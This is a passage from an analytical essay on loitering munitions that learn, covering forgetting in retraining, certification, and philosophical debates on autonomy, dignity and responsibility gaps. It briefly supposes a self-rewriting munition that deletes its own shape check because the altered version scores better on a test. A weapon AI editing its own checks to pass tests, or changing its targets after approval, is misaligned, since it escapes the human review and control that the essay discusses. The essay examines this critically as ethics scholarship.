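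Retraining at a base carries a similar risk. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a model that engineers train on many landscapes but then repeatedly tune and test in temperate Europe. It may then do badly in the tropics, even though its earlier training included tropical scenes. Ukraine's specialised models are openly built with this limitation. A model for one sector and one drone doesn't need to work elsewhere, as long as nobody sends it there.

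Computing power is the second difficulty. A recogniser with ten million weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 10 megabytes. A common way of training it needs four bytes for each weight, four more for the size of its correction, and eight for two running averages that steady the training steps. That comes to 160 megabytes, not counting the intermediate results for each picture. On a cheap drone that will last only minutes, training is a poor use of the chip and battery. Still, this is the least serious of the three difficulties, and it is shrinking. CSIS notes that the Vector, a reconnaissance drone in Ukrainian service, already carries an Nvidia computer built for AI, which could probably manage a small update.

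The third is certification, in which officials test one version of a product and approve it for service. If fifty munitions each learned from their own flights, they would soon be fifty different versions, none of which officials had approved. Aviation has been especially strict. According to Kohler, machine learning was historically prohibited in flight-critical systems because of the high risk and the lack of independent control.

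### Learning without forgetting

In 2017 DARPA started a programme called Lifelong Learning Machines to build systems that keep learning in use and retain what they have already learned. Much of the testing took place in simulations, including a driving simulator and the video game StarCraft II.

One well-known remedy from the same year came from Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*. They added a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

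$$L(w) = L_{\text{new}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^{*})^2$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new task, $w_i^{*}$ is the value a weight had after the old task, and $F_i$ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly training protects the old skill. Training can freely change weights that matter little to the old task, but it pulls important ones back toward their old values.

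Engineers could use this to protect a restraint, such as holding fire when someone raises their hands, provided they had pictures of raised hands from which to estimate $F_i$. Even then, the penalty discourages forgetting but doesn't rule it out, and a model stops learning if the penalty holds too many of its weights tightly in place.

Newer training methods cause less forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and measured how much its score on older questions fell. The score fell by 89 per cent when they retrained all the weights, but by 11 per cent when they changed only a small set of memory entries closely tied to the new facts. That is a big improvement for a chatbot, but few officers would accept a weapon that lost a tenth of its old skill each time it learned something new.

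Most of the military projects announced in 2026 try to speed up the people who adapt weapons, rather than build weapons that learn in the field. On 30 September the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin work in October 2027. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is meant to link operators with entrepreneurs in fast cycles of adaptation. Under this model, soldiers and engineers would adapt the drones.

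### Is retraining every few days any different?

For the people under the drones, the difference between a weapon that learns in the field and one that is updated remotely may be small. In either case, a fleet could ignore television vans one week and attack them the next. A remote update can spread an error to every munition at least as efficiently as a data link between them.

The human step matters because it adds knowledge the weapon doesn't have. A person labelling footage of the strikes near the television vans would label the radars and vans correctly, whatever had happened to the radar signal afterwards. If the test pictures included vans, the new model's scores on them would reveal the mistake before release, and an officer could keep the old version in service. If the faulty model was released anyway, investigators could look up which version hit the van and which pictures had trained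 it.

Engineers could build some of this into a field-learning weapon. It could log every update, run a fixed test on board and return to its last good settings if it failed the test. The label is much harder to supply in flight, because the weapon's own sensors misled it.

Human checking also delays corrections. If a drone with frozen software mistakes a new type of ambulance for an armoured carrier, it will keep making that mistake until an update arrives. A drone that learns in the field might correct itself sooner, if its sensor data contained evidence of the error.

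The check also depends on how carefully people do it. At ten seconds a frame, one person would need about seven working years to look once through five million frames. The Avengers team developed AI models to help with labelling, and Schaefer expects AI tools to organise the data, write test scenarios and compare candidate models as well. As the cycle gets shorter, people will look at fewer pictures and more summary scores. Once someone is approving a new version every morning based on a score from another model, the process differs little in practice from learning in the field, apart from the person's sign-off.

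The American rules leave room for weapons to keep learning once fielded. The Pentagon directive requires a new review after a substantial change, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that it doesn't define "substantial" or say how often officials should re-evaluate a retrained model. A team that retrains a model weekly makes 52 changes a year, which could add up to a substantial change even though each could be too small to trigger a review.

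They propose regulating military AI by how it behaves rather than by labels such as "fully autonomous". A system would get extra oversight if it relied on machine learning in a way that brings risks peculiar to AI, such as misidentifying targets or performing worse in unfamiliar places, and if it also contributed to decisions about lethal force, even just by advising. The frozen and field-learning munitions would both meet these criteria, as would a targeting system that never fires anything, but the fixed-rule munition would not. They reject definitions as demanding as China's because those would exempt most of the systems now deployed.

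Simmons-Edler and colleagues list "drift", a decline in performance after deployment, as a risk. A model that learns in the field can drift because its weights change. A frozen model can also drift because conditions change, for example when the enemy repaints its trucks. Monitoring weapons after deployment, which the researchers recommend, would help with both. But a frozen model is still the weapon officials approved, even if they didn't test it in the new conditions, whereas nobody has approved a model whose weights have since changed. The researchers' two criteria treat these cases alike. A regulator who cares about the difference would need to add a third criterion, which is whether a person examined the current version before it was used.

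## What separates autonomy from automation morally?

Whether a person has examined a weapon's current version matters only if something is wrong with letting the weapon make decisions on its own. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with it, and some doubt that anything is.

Philosophers mostly describe the difference between automated and autonomous machines as one of degree. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, calls autonomous systems more flexible in responding to their surroundings, and hence less predictable. Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, focuses on design instead, defining an automated machine by its behaviour and an autonomous agent by the objective it pursues. Engineers give the fixed-rule munition a behaviour (steer toward these frequencies) and the field-learning munition an objective (make radar signals stop). A moral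 difference needs some further explanation, since a chess program is also more flexible than a thermostat and nobody thinks that makes it morally worse.

Autonomy may differ morally from automation because nobody picked the particular target, or because nobody wrote the rule used to pick it. The difference may instead be that the machine exercises something like judgement, which it should not do, or that it has replaced a person who could have held fire. The loitering munition is a good test of these ideas because all four versions fly and explode in the same way. In this comparison, none of them waits for a person to approve the strike.

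### Nobody picked the target

Suppose the enemy has twelve radar trucks and a commander sends six munitions, which destroy six of the trucks. No person chose which six. Leveringhaus splits decisions like this into a macro-choice and a micro-choice. In his example, a programmer called Tam makes the macro-choice by sending a weapon to kill enemy combatants. The weapon makes the micro-choice when it kills one soldier rather than either of two others, and perhaps nobody can ever find out why it killed that one.

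Leveringhaus doesn't think the machine's micro-choice wrongs the soldier it kills. An artillery operator who fires a mortar at enemy positions can't say why the shell killed one man and spared the next, except that the dead man was a combatant in the wrong place. Leveringhaus thinks the same explanation is enough when a machine kills.

With all four munitions, the user does not choose which truck is hit, and the same is true of a minefield. In 2018 the ICRC raised the concern that a person's intention is not linked to each attack. It applied this concern to both "dumb" and sophisticated weapons, and added that machine learning increases the uncertainty.

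The mortar comparison depends on the weapon staying within the category of targets people gave it, and learning can break that condition. Leveringhaus assumes the condition holds, saying that a weapon programmed to hunt tanks can attack only things in that category, however hard it is to predict which tank. For the fixed-rule munition, the category is the list of signals. The frozen munition's category is less precise, since its model may classify a few fuel tankers as radar trucks, but the boundary stays where it was when people tested the weapon.

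The field-learning munition can change what kinds of object it attacks. If it dives on a television van, nobody can explain the crew's deaths by saying that they were combatants in the wrong place. Mortar shells also kill bystanders, but the operator knows roughly how far a shell can stray. Leveringhaus's reply therefore works for the choice among twelve radar trucks but not for the shift from trucks to vans.

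He could accept this easily, because later in the same chapter he worries about a robot that "learns" from one child throwing a rock at it that children in general are threats. (With small training steps, a single rock would barely change the weights. It would take many such incidents, or designers who made attacks on the robot count very heavily.)

### Nobody wrote the rule

Some philosophers deny that the weapon chooses anything, even at the micro level. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Robillard (2017) argues that critics are incoherent when they describe the weapon as making genuine decisions but not being responsible for them. In his view, the weapon is either a human institution, in the form of decision procedures that people have built into a machine, or a genuine agent. If it is an agent, it can bear responsibility and may have rights of its own, and people might wrong it by switching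 it off or making it fight their wars.

Robillard favours the first possibility. In a newspaper essay, *The ‘Killer Robots’ Are Us*, he asks readers to imagine a group of people carrying out by hand exactly the procedure the robot's software runs. He thinks that moving the procedure from people to software makes no moral difference, and so what looks like the machine's decision is one its makers took earlier.

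Leveringhaus agrees with part of this. In *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018), he treats the weapons as carrying out their programmers' targeting decisions. In *Much Ado About Killer Robots* (2013), he pointed out that soldiers don't choose their own targets either, and that armed forces that let machines decide whom to kill would in effect abolish themselves.

Robillard's office analogy fits the fixed-rule munition well. Clerks with the list of radar signals could do the munition's job, though slowly. Any of them could identify the rule that made a truck a target, and the office would have a record of who issued it.

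Now suppose the clerks are given the frozen munition's ten million weights instead. They multiply and add for months and arrive at a score of 0.93. None of them knows what was in the picture, and nobody upstairs knows why it scores 0.93. The engineers decided which pictures to label and how to measure error, and somebody decided that the test results were good enough. The clerks are carrying out those decisions, but those decisions don't include the rule that picks out targets.

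The clerks would also adjust the weights after every strike according to a formula in the case of the field-learning munition. For the self-rewriting one, they would draft new instructions for themselves and adopt any that passed a test. In both cases people make their decisions at an earlier stage, when they choose the formula or the test.

Robillard has a decent answer to this. Institutions also drift away from what their founders intended. Officers at a police station can develop a habit of stopping certain drivers without being ordered to, and it is still a police station. In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, a blog post from the same year, he concedes that the weapon may act in ways none of its makers intended, and he attributes this to the blind spots of every large collective effort. The comparison with an institution is therefore a better account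 of weapons that learn than his claim that the programmers' intentions are written into the software.

But police officers have to carry out a police station's bad habit, and any of them may notice it and object. The clerks in the hall can't object to an attack on a television van because none of them sees a van.

Robillard also concedes that he may be wrong about learning, and that the machine's learning algorithms might make its decisions truly its own. In that case, he says, the weapon would be a genuine agent and not some "weird moral chimera". This leaves out cases like a war dog, which picks whom to bite by a rule nobody wrote and isn't an institution, but which nobody would put on trial. Robillard can rightly reply that a dog is not an agent in the morally relevant sense, and that questions about the bite should go to the handler. But a weapon, like the dog, could fail to be a moral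 agent without merely carrying out people's decisions.

Learning weakens only the second claim. Robillard would do better to drop it, since he needs only the first to conclude that there are no killer robots, "just us". Robert Sparrow and Andreas Matthias doubt that the people behind a mistake a machine has learned can fairly be blamed for it, but that is a separate question.

MacIntosh (2017) reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite premise, that the robot can be called an agent. He argues that deploying one is like sending a soldier into battle or a lawyer into a trial, because people hand a task to an agent they will not directly control, and that morality and law already have ways to deal with this. He therefore finds little philosophically challenging, apart from what the limits of the technology imply for handing over tasks responsibly.

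That exception is broad. A lawyer whose client wants to win knows without being told not to poison the judge. The field-learning munition can only use whether the signal stopped. People can delegate tasks to each other in a few words because the person given the task fills in what was left unsaid. A learning weapon also fills in these gaps, but from correlations.

### Something like judgement

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser set out to find an objection to autonomous weapons that better engineering could not remove. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions, in *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), lays out their first argument as follows:

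1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify moral judgement, that is, reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can codify it.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

They focus mostly on the second premise. They draw on John McDowell, who argued that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, will sometimes strike people as wrong. They also cite Jonathan Dancy, who held that moral judgement always responds to the details of the particular case and does not need general principles.

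Machine learning casts doubt on the first premise. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that programmers can have a machine infer its own moral principles from a large set of sample cases, without writing any of them down. The frozen munition already works this way for radar trucks. Its engineers might do the same with proportionality, if enough officers labelled enough cases and roughly agreed. The codification argument is therefore strong against the fixed-rule munition but weak against the other three.

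The argument is weak against a munition that stops learning before deployment as well as one that keeps learning in the field, so its weakness doesn't depend on continued learning. Learning in the field may make things worse, because a munition that learns from a radar signal going quiet gets none of the moral judgement that officers pass on, however imperfectly, when they label cases.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also distinguish three kinds of mistake a fighter can make. An empirical mistake is getting the facts wrong, such as taking a camera for a gun. A practical mistake is carrying out a sound decision badly, such as firing a moment too late. A moral mistake is failing to weigh the facts properly, even when they are all known. They concede that machines may come to make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than soldiers do. Philosophical Disquisitions gives an example with invented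 figures, in which a soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time and a machine with none does so 5 per cent of the time, which makes it hard to insist on sending the soldier.

Their second argument is meant to meet that challenge. They argue that even a machine that always did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons, and fighters' reasons have mattered in the just war tradition since Augustine. Purves and Jenkins later returned to this argument with Skerker in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, where they explain that acting for a reason requires something like beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness. They also admit that the objection "cuts both ways", because a machine without reasons can't kill out of hatred or revenge. If most soldiers act from evil motives, people who care about motives ought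 to welcome the machines.

Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, takes up the same weakness and argues that sending autonomous weapons can be morally preferable because real soldiers fall short of the ideal. Young also considers whether a weapon's behaviour might directly express its commander's reasons for deploying it. This is plausible for the fixed-rule munition, which dives on the listed radars that the commander wanted destroyed.

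The reply that the commander supplies the reasons for a strike is much less plausible when a munition that learns in the field dives on television vans. The commander had no reason to attack vans, and neither did the munition. Earlier strikes changed its weights, and the new weights caused the dive, but this causal history doesn't supply a justification that anyone held. Learning therefore removes one reply to the right-reasons argument, though the argument keeps all its existing weaknesses.

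### An impression of choice

A weapon that learns can appear to have reasons even if learning doesn't give it any. Ross Bellaby, who teaches politics at the University of Sheffield, thinks this appearance misleads people. In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (2021), he distinguishes being autonomous from having autonomy. A machine is autonomous if it acts without anyone overseeing its decisions. It has autonomy only if it can examine everything its makers gave it, including its goals and way of reasoning, and reject any of it.

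In Bellaby's view, machine learning produces a complex and adaptive kind of automation. The weapon extrapolates from examples to cases its programmers never considered, and the further a case is from those examples, the more likely the result is to surprise them. These surprises give people the impression that the machine made up its own mind. Orders and years of conditioning may also limit a soldier, but Bellaby says these limits aren't built into the soldier's being, and a soldier can refuse.

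This is convincing for the fixed-rule and frozen munitions, and it corrects the common description of the field-learning one as changing its mind. That munition attacked vans in the afternoon because a formula had raised some scores, and it never had a view about vans to change.

The self-rewriting munition is a harder case for Bellaby, because much of his argument depends on code. He says the machine is not a full ethical agent because its programming restricts it. A munition that can replace its own program, including the part that governs replacements, is not restricted in quite the same way. If it deletes its shape check to speed up the search, it has rewritten one of its makers' basic assumptions, and the ability to do that is one of Bellaby's requirements for autonomy.

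The munition tried a version without a shape check, and that version scored better on a test. But the munition cannot judge whether the test was worth passing, so it would still be odd to say that it disagreed with its makers about shape checks. Bellaby rests his conclusion on the limits of code, but the conclusion holds if he bases it on this inability to reflect instead.

Bellaby also sets a very high bar for autonomy. The machine would need a standard by which to re-examine its principles, then another by which to re-examine that standard, and so on without end. He accepts that human autonomy comes in degrees and that people start from values they have simply by being human, but he requires a machine to break completely with its starting point. No soldier has ever met the demand for endless re-examination, including one who refuses to shell a village. Being able to recognise the village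 as a reason to stop may be enough for autonomy. The munition can't do that either, so Bellaby doesn't need the stricter requirement to show that it lacks autonomy.

If a machine ever met the high standard, he adds, it could decide to defy its owners, which would make it useless as a weapon.

### The dignity objection

Many people feel that a machine should not decide who lives and who dies, and that being killed by one is an affront to human dignity. Landmines are an obvious difficulty for this view, as they are for the complaint about pity, because they have always killed without understanding anything.

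Leveringhaus makes the same point about crewed weapons. In NATO's war over Kosovo, bomber crews flew at 15,000 feet, dropped their bombs at given coordinates and never saw their targets. He finds it hard to imagine that they were thinking mainly about the value of human life. Critics can reply that the crews at least had lives of their own to value, and Heller describes a related view that the decision to use lethal force requires a fighter who can suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice. Leveringhaus is not persuaded and argues that either all this distant killing threatens dignity, which would support pacifism, or none of it does.

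Skerker and colleagues offer the best reply, trying to explain why a machine differs from both the bomber and the mine. They start from the idea, common among soldiers, that enemies in uniform may kill each other without wronging each other. In their account, each soldier has given up the right not to be attacked, but only toward enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and in return may attack enemy soldiers on the same terms.

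Nobody can give such a permission to a thing that cannot have duties. To have the relevant duties, one must appreciate what a life is worth to the person living it. People learn this partly from having projects of their own and knowing that they will die, and a machine has neither projects nor such knowledge. The officer who deploys the machine also cannot pass his own permission on to it, just as an accountant with permission to see a client's papers cannot pass that permission on to another firm.

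On this argument, a rifle is acceptable because the soldier who fires it does the targeting. An autonomous weapon does its own targeting, so the officer who uses it has outsourced the killing to something the victim never agreed to be killed by. A missile officer in a submarine may be very far from the people he kills, but he can still grapple with what he is doing. By the same reasoning, the soldier who buries a mine presumably does the targeting, rather than the mine itself.

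Skerker and colleagues say that a machine can't tell moral rules from the rules of a game or of matching shirts and ties. That part of their argument is dated, because today's chatbots easily tell such rules apart. The argument now has to rest on the claim that a machine can't feel the authority of moral rules or the weight of a death, which nobody seriously disputes, at least for the munition.

The greater weakness is where they draw the line between a tool and a delegate. An anonymous referee posed a dilemma: a simple weapon is only a tool, and a weapon sophisticated enough to obey the laws of war must be a moral agent. They accept the first half but reject the second, since a machine could obey the laws very well just by making few empirical and practical mistakes. But this means their objection applies only to excellent machines. On their view, a superb munition wrongs every soldier it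 kills even if it hits only lawful targets, while a crude one that burns the wrong crew is just a tool. A munition that improved enough in the field could also change from a tool into a delegate within a week.

A better question is who determines what counts as a target. People do for the fixed-rule munition, so it is a tool even though it finds the truck by itself. With the frozen munition, people examined a learned rule and adopted it, much as a commander adopts a plan that somebody else drew up. But the field-learning munition may use a rule that nobody has adopted, and the self-rewriting munition may run a new routine that nobody has adopted. These two are the clearest cases of outsourcing. On this amended version, learning in the field strengthens the claim that the officer has delegated the killing. Field learning doesn't affect the claim that the delegate doesn't understand killing,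 because the frozen munition understands just as little.

Skerker and colleagues, who call their objection novel, say that soldiers would also be wronged if the enemy sent an army of trained dogs or children against them, because neither can bear the duties. By that comparison, the wrong is at least as old as war dogs, although the objection may be a new account of it.

The argument also rests on the moral equality of enemy soldiers, which many philosophers of war reject, and it leaves for another occasion the question of why conscripts should count as having given anything up. Its authors offer it mainly as an explanation of why people recoil from killing by robot. (One of them admits to not finding it worse than being killed by a terrorist.)

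### Someone who could have held fire

Leveringhaus argues that a weapon can be morally problematic without being repugnant. He is replying to the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who in 2019 called machines that kill without human involvement "morally repugnant". An autonomous robot with a flamethrower would be repugnant because of the flamethrower. Leveringhaus's objection to autonomy itself is more modest, and he calls it the Argument from Human Agency.

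Leveringhaus argues that a soldier ordered to shoot can decline, and many have, but an autonomous weapon kills once it has selected a human target. By removing people from the point where the weapon fires, armed forces make it impossible to revise the decision to kill. In his view, killing is rarely desirable even when it is permissible, and something is lost when nobody can reconsider. He doesn't claim that an enemy combatant has a right to be spared.

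Other writers see little new in that loss. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) places AI at the end of a long trend, including artillery and strategic bombing, in which technology moves those who use force away from those who suffer it. It argues that AI speeds up this trend without changing the moral structure of war. Leveringhaus accepts much of this, but he replies that even the bomber pilot over Kosovo had to decide whether to push the button, while nobody has that choice after launching an autonomous weapon. He also accepts that people might be right to use autonomous weapons if they saved enough lives to outweigh the loss, but says their defenders would have to show that they do.

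His argument applies equally to all four munitions and to the mine, regardless of who wrote the rule. Requiring a person to approve each strike would meet it in every version. A recall signal would partly meet it, because the commander could change the decision until the last few seconds.

Learning makes that second remedy less reliable, because commanders need to know what a weapon would now attack in order to reconsider their decision to use it. If the commander of the fixed-rule munitions hears that television crews have arrived, he can check the list of signals and call the munitions back if the crews' signals are on it. The commander of the field-learning munitions may see no reason to call them back because they haven't attacked vans all morning, even though what they have learned since could have changed that.

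The same point applies to Leveringhaus's main reason for calling autonomous weapons problematic. He thinks deploying them is reckless, with few exceptions such as in extremely remote areas, because the technology is inherently unpredictable and not just open to reckless use. But he attributes this unpredictability to autonomy in general, and the charge doesn't fit the fixed-rule munition. Anyone with its list can predict what kind of signal will attract it, though not which truck it will hit. The charge fits the frozen munition to the extent that it meets scenes unlike those in its tests. It fits the field-learning and self-rewriting munitions best, because even a commander who knew in the morning exactly what they would attack could be wrong by the afternoon.

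## Who is responsible for what a weapon has learned?

Some philosophers think that if a munition that learns in the field kills the crew of a television van, nobody is to blame. They call this a responsibility gap, meaning a wrongful harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible because no one could foresee or control it. This is the strongest argument that learning weapons raise a new problem, since the learning itself is supposed to create the gap.

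### How the maker loses control

Andreas Matthias applied the term to learning machines in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He was writing about machines in general and mentioned weapons only in a list of examples.

He starts from the way people usually share out blame for machines. A manual describes what a machine will do, and whoever switches it on accepts responsibility for that. If it does something else, its maker is responsible. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house with one has himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, the blame falls on the manufacturer. The argument then runs as follows:

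1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they have control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. A machine that learns in operation changes the rules it acts on, in response to surroundings its maker never saw.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator can predict those changes, even in principle, so neither has enough control over what the machine does because of them.
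4. It would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible.
5. Society must give up such machines or accept a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

One of Matthias's examples is a Mars vehicle that films each stretch of ground it crosses, records how hard the crossing was, and steers by those records. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no order that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound, the code was correct, and the vehicle made the misleading records on Mars.

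The maker's control shrinks by stages in his account, depending on how the maker builds the machine.

| Technique | What the maker loses | Nearest munition |
|---|---|---|
| Program written line by line | Nothing; the programmer can find and fix every error | Fixed-rule |
| Expert system, which draws conclusions from written facts and rules | Control over the order of the steps, though anyone can still read and correct the rules | Fixed-rule |
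| Neural network, trained on examples | Readable rules; the maker can only infer from tests what the network has learned | Frozen |
| Reinforcement learning, by trial and error in use | A finished product to test; the maker must allow errors so that the machine can improve | Field-learning |
| Genetic programming, which breeds programs | Authorship of the code itself | Self-rewriting, if the breeding continues in use |

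Genetic methods work much like the process Gaak's keepers used. To find a way through a maze, software creates many random routes, discards those that run into walls, and combines parts of the rest until one route gets through. Genetic programming applies the same process to whole programs instead of routes. Matthias adds that when a machine moves around on its own, its maker can no longer watch it and may learn of a fault too late to intervene.

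The table combines the loss of the ability to read how a machine works with the loss of the ability to check it by testing. Nobody can read a neural network, but if the network is frozen, earlier test results still describe it. Engineers can also breed a program in the laboratory, then stop and examine the result. The maker loses the ability to check the machine by testing only when it keeps changing in use, and Matthias's phrase "in principle" is most convincing in that case.

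Some of his argument applies equally to machines that never change. He dismisses statistical assurances, saying that even if 97 per cent of lifts run almost perfectly, a given lift may still fail. Tests can't guarantee that a weapon won't fail either, even if its software never changes. He also describes software that looks for lung cancer cells and leans towards false alarms, because a missed cancer is worse. He thinks the programmer has done everything possible and is not to blame when the software's false alarm frightens a healthy patient. That software need not learn anything after a clinic installs it.

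The last step of Matthias's argument, that people will not give up learning machines, is the weakest when applied to weapons. He thinks people need these machines for space exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis. But armed forces can do without weapons that learn in the field, and as far as outsiders can tell, they do without them now.

### The surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) accepted, at least for war, the conclusion Matthias thought unrealistic. He imagines an aircraft, directed by sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are clearly trying to surrender. The machine has the facts right and acts for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that it wants revenge for robots the enemy destroyed. A person who did this would be tried for a war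 crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine does it.

The programmers might be responsible. But if they warned the buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, Sparrow thinks responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience may make choices that reflect its experience more than its programming. Blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

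Armed forces usually hold the commanding officer responsible because he took the risk of using the weapon. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons. But the more a machine really chooses its own targets, the less the officer's orders determine what it does, and at some point punishing him for its choices becomes unfair.

The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Holding someone responsible means regarding them as a fit subject for punishment, and Sparrow argues that punishment has to make the offender suffer. People could dock a robot's wages or lock it up, but it is hard to see how either would make it suffer. If it could suffer in a way that moved people to pity, it would count as a moral person, and sending it to war in place of a human would no longer spare a person the dangers of war.

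Sparrow compares the weapon with a child soldier. A child makes decisions that the adults in charge do not control, but does not understand killing well enough to deserve punishment for it. Sparrow expects intelligent weapons to remain in the same position for the foreseeable future. An army could still decide to punish the commanding officer whatever the weapon did. That would be unfair to the officer, though punishing nobody would also wrong the people killed. Sparrow argues that killing people when no one can answer for it treats them like vermin. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it.

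Sparrow uses learning only to excuse the programmers. He excuses the commander because the machine acts for ends of its own. If the weapon were merely unpredictable, he writes, using it would be like firing long-range artillery, and the commander would answer for shells that fell in the wrong place. The field-learning munition has no ends of its own, because people gave it the goal of silencing radars and it still has that goal when it dives on a van. By Sparrow's test, its commander resembles an artillery officer whose guns shift their aim a little after every shot. His argument would excuse the commander of a machine that did have its own ends, even if the machine had stopped learning years before.

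Sparrow's moral principle also applies to weapons that don't learn. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies. Matthias's argument is therefore the one that depends on a machine changing after deployment, and the replies matter most where they address it.

### Three questions about the gap

In *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (2023), Ann-Katrien Oimann sorts the debate about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) by asking whether the responsibility gap exists, whether it is new, and whether anyone can close it. She sets aside easy cases, such as an engineer who programs a weapon to attack civilians. In the hard cases, a weapon does harm although nobody intended it or was careless.

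People who disagree about whether the responsibility gap exists often mean different things by it. Those who believe in it are talking about whether individual users are morally responsible for what a weapon has already done. Oimann says an engineer's duty to design carefully does not fill that gap. The gap also differs from the problem of many hands, where so many people contributed to a disaster that nobody can work out each person's share, because in that case at least the group is responsible. She traces much of the remaining disagreement to whether people think of the weapon as a tool or as something closer to a soldier.

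Some writers accept the responsibility gap but deny that it is new. According to Oimann, Patrick Taylor Smith argues that human soldiers already cause deaths that nobody answers for. Sebastian Köhler compares the machines to police dogs and racehorses. If a handler has taken every proper precaution and the dog still bites a child, Köhler calls the bite an accident and sees no need to look for a culprit.

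Oimann counts Matthias, Sparrow and Roff among those who think the responsibility gap can't be closed. Others propose remedies, and she finds fault with all of them. The simplest is a better flight recorder, which could show which strike changed which weight in the weapon's model. She objects, correctly, that this would trace causes without settling whether anyone deserves blame. But a good log would also show who was warned and when, and blame often depends on that.

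### Blame for taking the risk

The most natural reply is that nobody should have launched an unpredictable weapon. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025), who discusses "self-learning" weapons directly, argues that politicians and commanders are responsible for the terrible and unpredictable things a weapon does if they knew, or should have known, that it might do such things and used it anyway. In his view, designers, manufacturers and operators who knew of the risk share the responsibility.

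Lode Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), defend a similar view with the example of a driver who has epilepsy. He has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He could not control the car at that moment, but most people would still hold him responsible, because he knew he might have a seizure and chose to drive. Lauwaert and Oimann conclude that responsibility does not require control over events once they are under way. Similarly, a commander who uses an autonomous weapon knows that it could kill civilians, even though he does not know when or where.

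Their reply answers Matthias's point about control better than his point about knowledge. They concede that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm. The driver's case is easy to judge partly because he had a poor reason to take the risk. If his doctors had cleared him to drive after ten years without a seizure, most people would call the crash bad luck. Likewise, a commander who chose the munition because it had killed fewer civilians in tests than any alternative may have done nothing wrong, even though it killed a van crew.

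A more exact version of the reply keeps the demand for control but asks what the commander controls. One definition says that he controls an outcome if he can give an order such that:

1. if he gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
2. if he did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

The commander controls whether an area is exposed to the risk of a strike, since no munition flies without his order. He does not control which truck is destroyed, because in a slightly different situation the munition would have hit another. Someone who fires blindly into a crowd has no more control than that, and we still hold him responsible even though he did not choose his victim.

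This makes the commander responsible for the risk, but not yet for the deaths in the van. The man firing into the crowd is plainly guilty because he had no good reason to shoot, so the reply still depends on whether the commander had good reason to take the risk. Learning makes that harder to judge. The risk he accepts when he launches a frozen munition depends on the place and the enemy, but a munition that learns in the field can add to the risk after launch.

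Miller suggests reducing the uncertainty by stopping the weapon from learning during a mission. He also mentions small warheads, short ranges and places that civilians left long ago. Stopping the learning would turn the field-learning munition into a frozen one that changes only between missions, so it removes the difficulty by giving up what made the weapon different.

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* warns that commanders under pressure to act fast may use such systems as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility. Belief in a responsibility gap could itself do harm, because officers who have heard that nobody can answer for a learning weapon have an excuse not to take responsibility for it.

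### Soldiers, dogs and children

Commanders already answer for people they cannot fully predict. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is liable for his subordinates' crimes if he had effective control over them, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Marcus Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that autonomous weapons could fit into the chain of command, which divides responsibility among decision-makers at each level and limits what those below may do.

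Oimann points out several difficulties. Commanders train their soldiers, but people far from the battlefield largely determine how a weapon behaves. It is also hard to say how much a commander should know about complex software. Some lawyers add that the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, which a machine cannot commit. (He would still answer for his own orders.)

A chain of command also depends on people reporting what they see. If a private becomes too quick to shoot, his sergeant may notice and tell the captain, who then has reason to know of the problem. Dog handlers, too, can often see a dog becoming aggressive. But nobody sees a change in a munition's weights unless engineers have built a way to detect it and someone looks.

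In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reject Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers. They accept that nobody may be fully responsible when a child kills someone and the parents had no reason to expect it. But they have no doubt that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and the adults who helped him are responsible for killings by the children the group abducted and armed in central Africa. They argue that giving weapons to children is negligent even in a better cause, because children lack the competence to use them, and compare it to letting a learner driver take a car out alone.

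Simpson and Müller are right about Kony, and the comparison with a learner driver also covers a commander who launches a weapon he knows is unfit. It fits a munition that learns in the field less well. A learner driver becomes competent before he takes his test and answers for his own driving afterwards, whereas the munition may become less competent after passing its test and can never answer for anything. Whoever handed it over was not negligent in the way they describe, unless he should have expected the decline.

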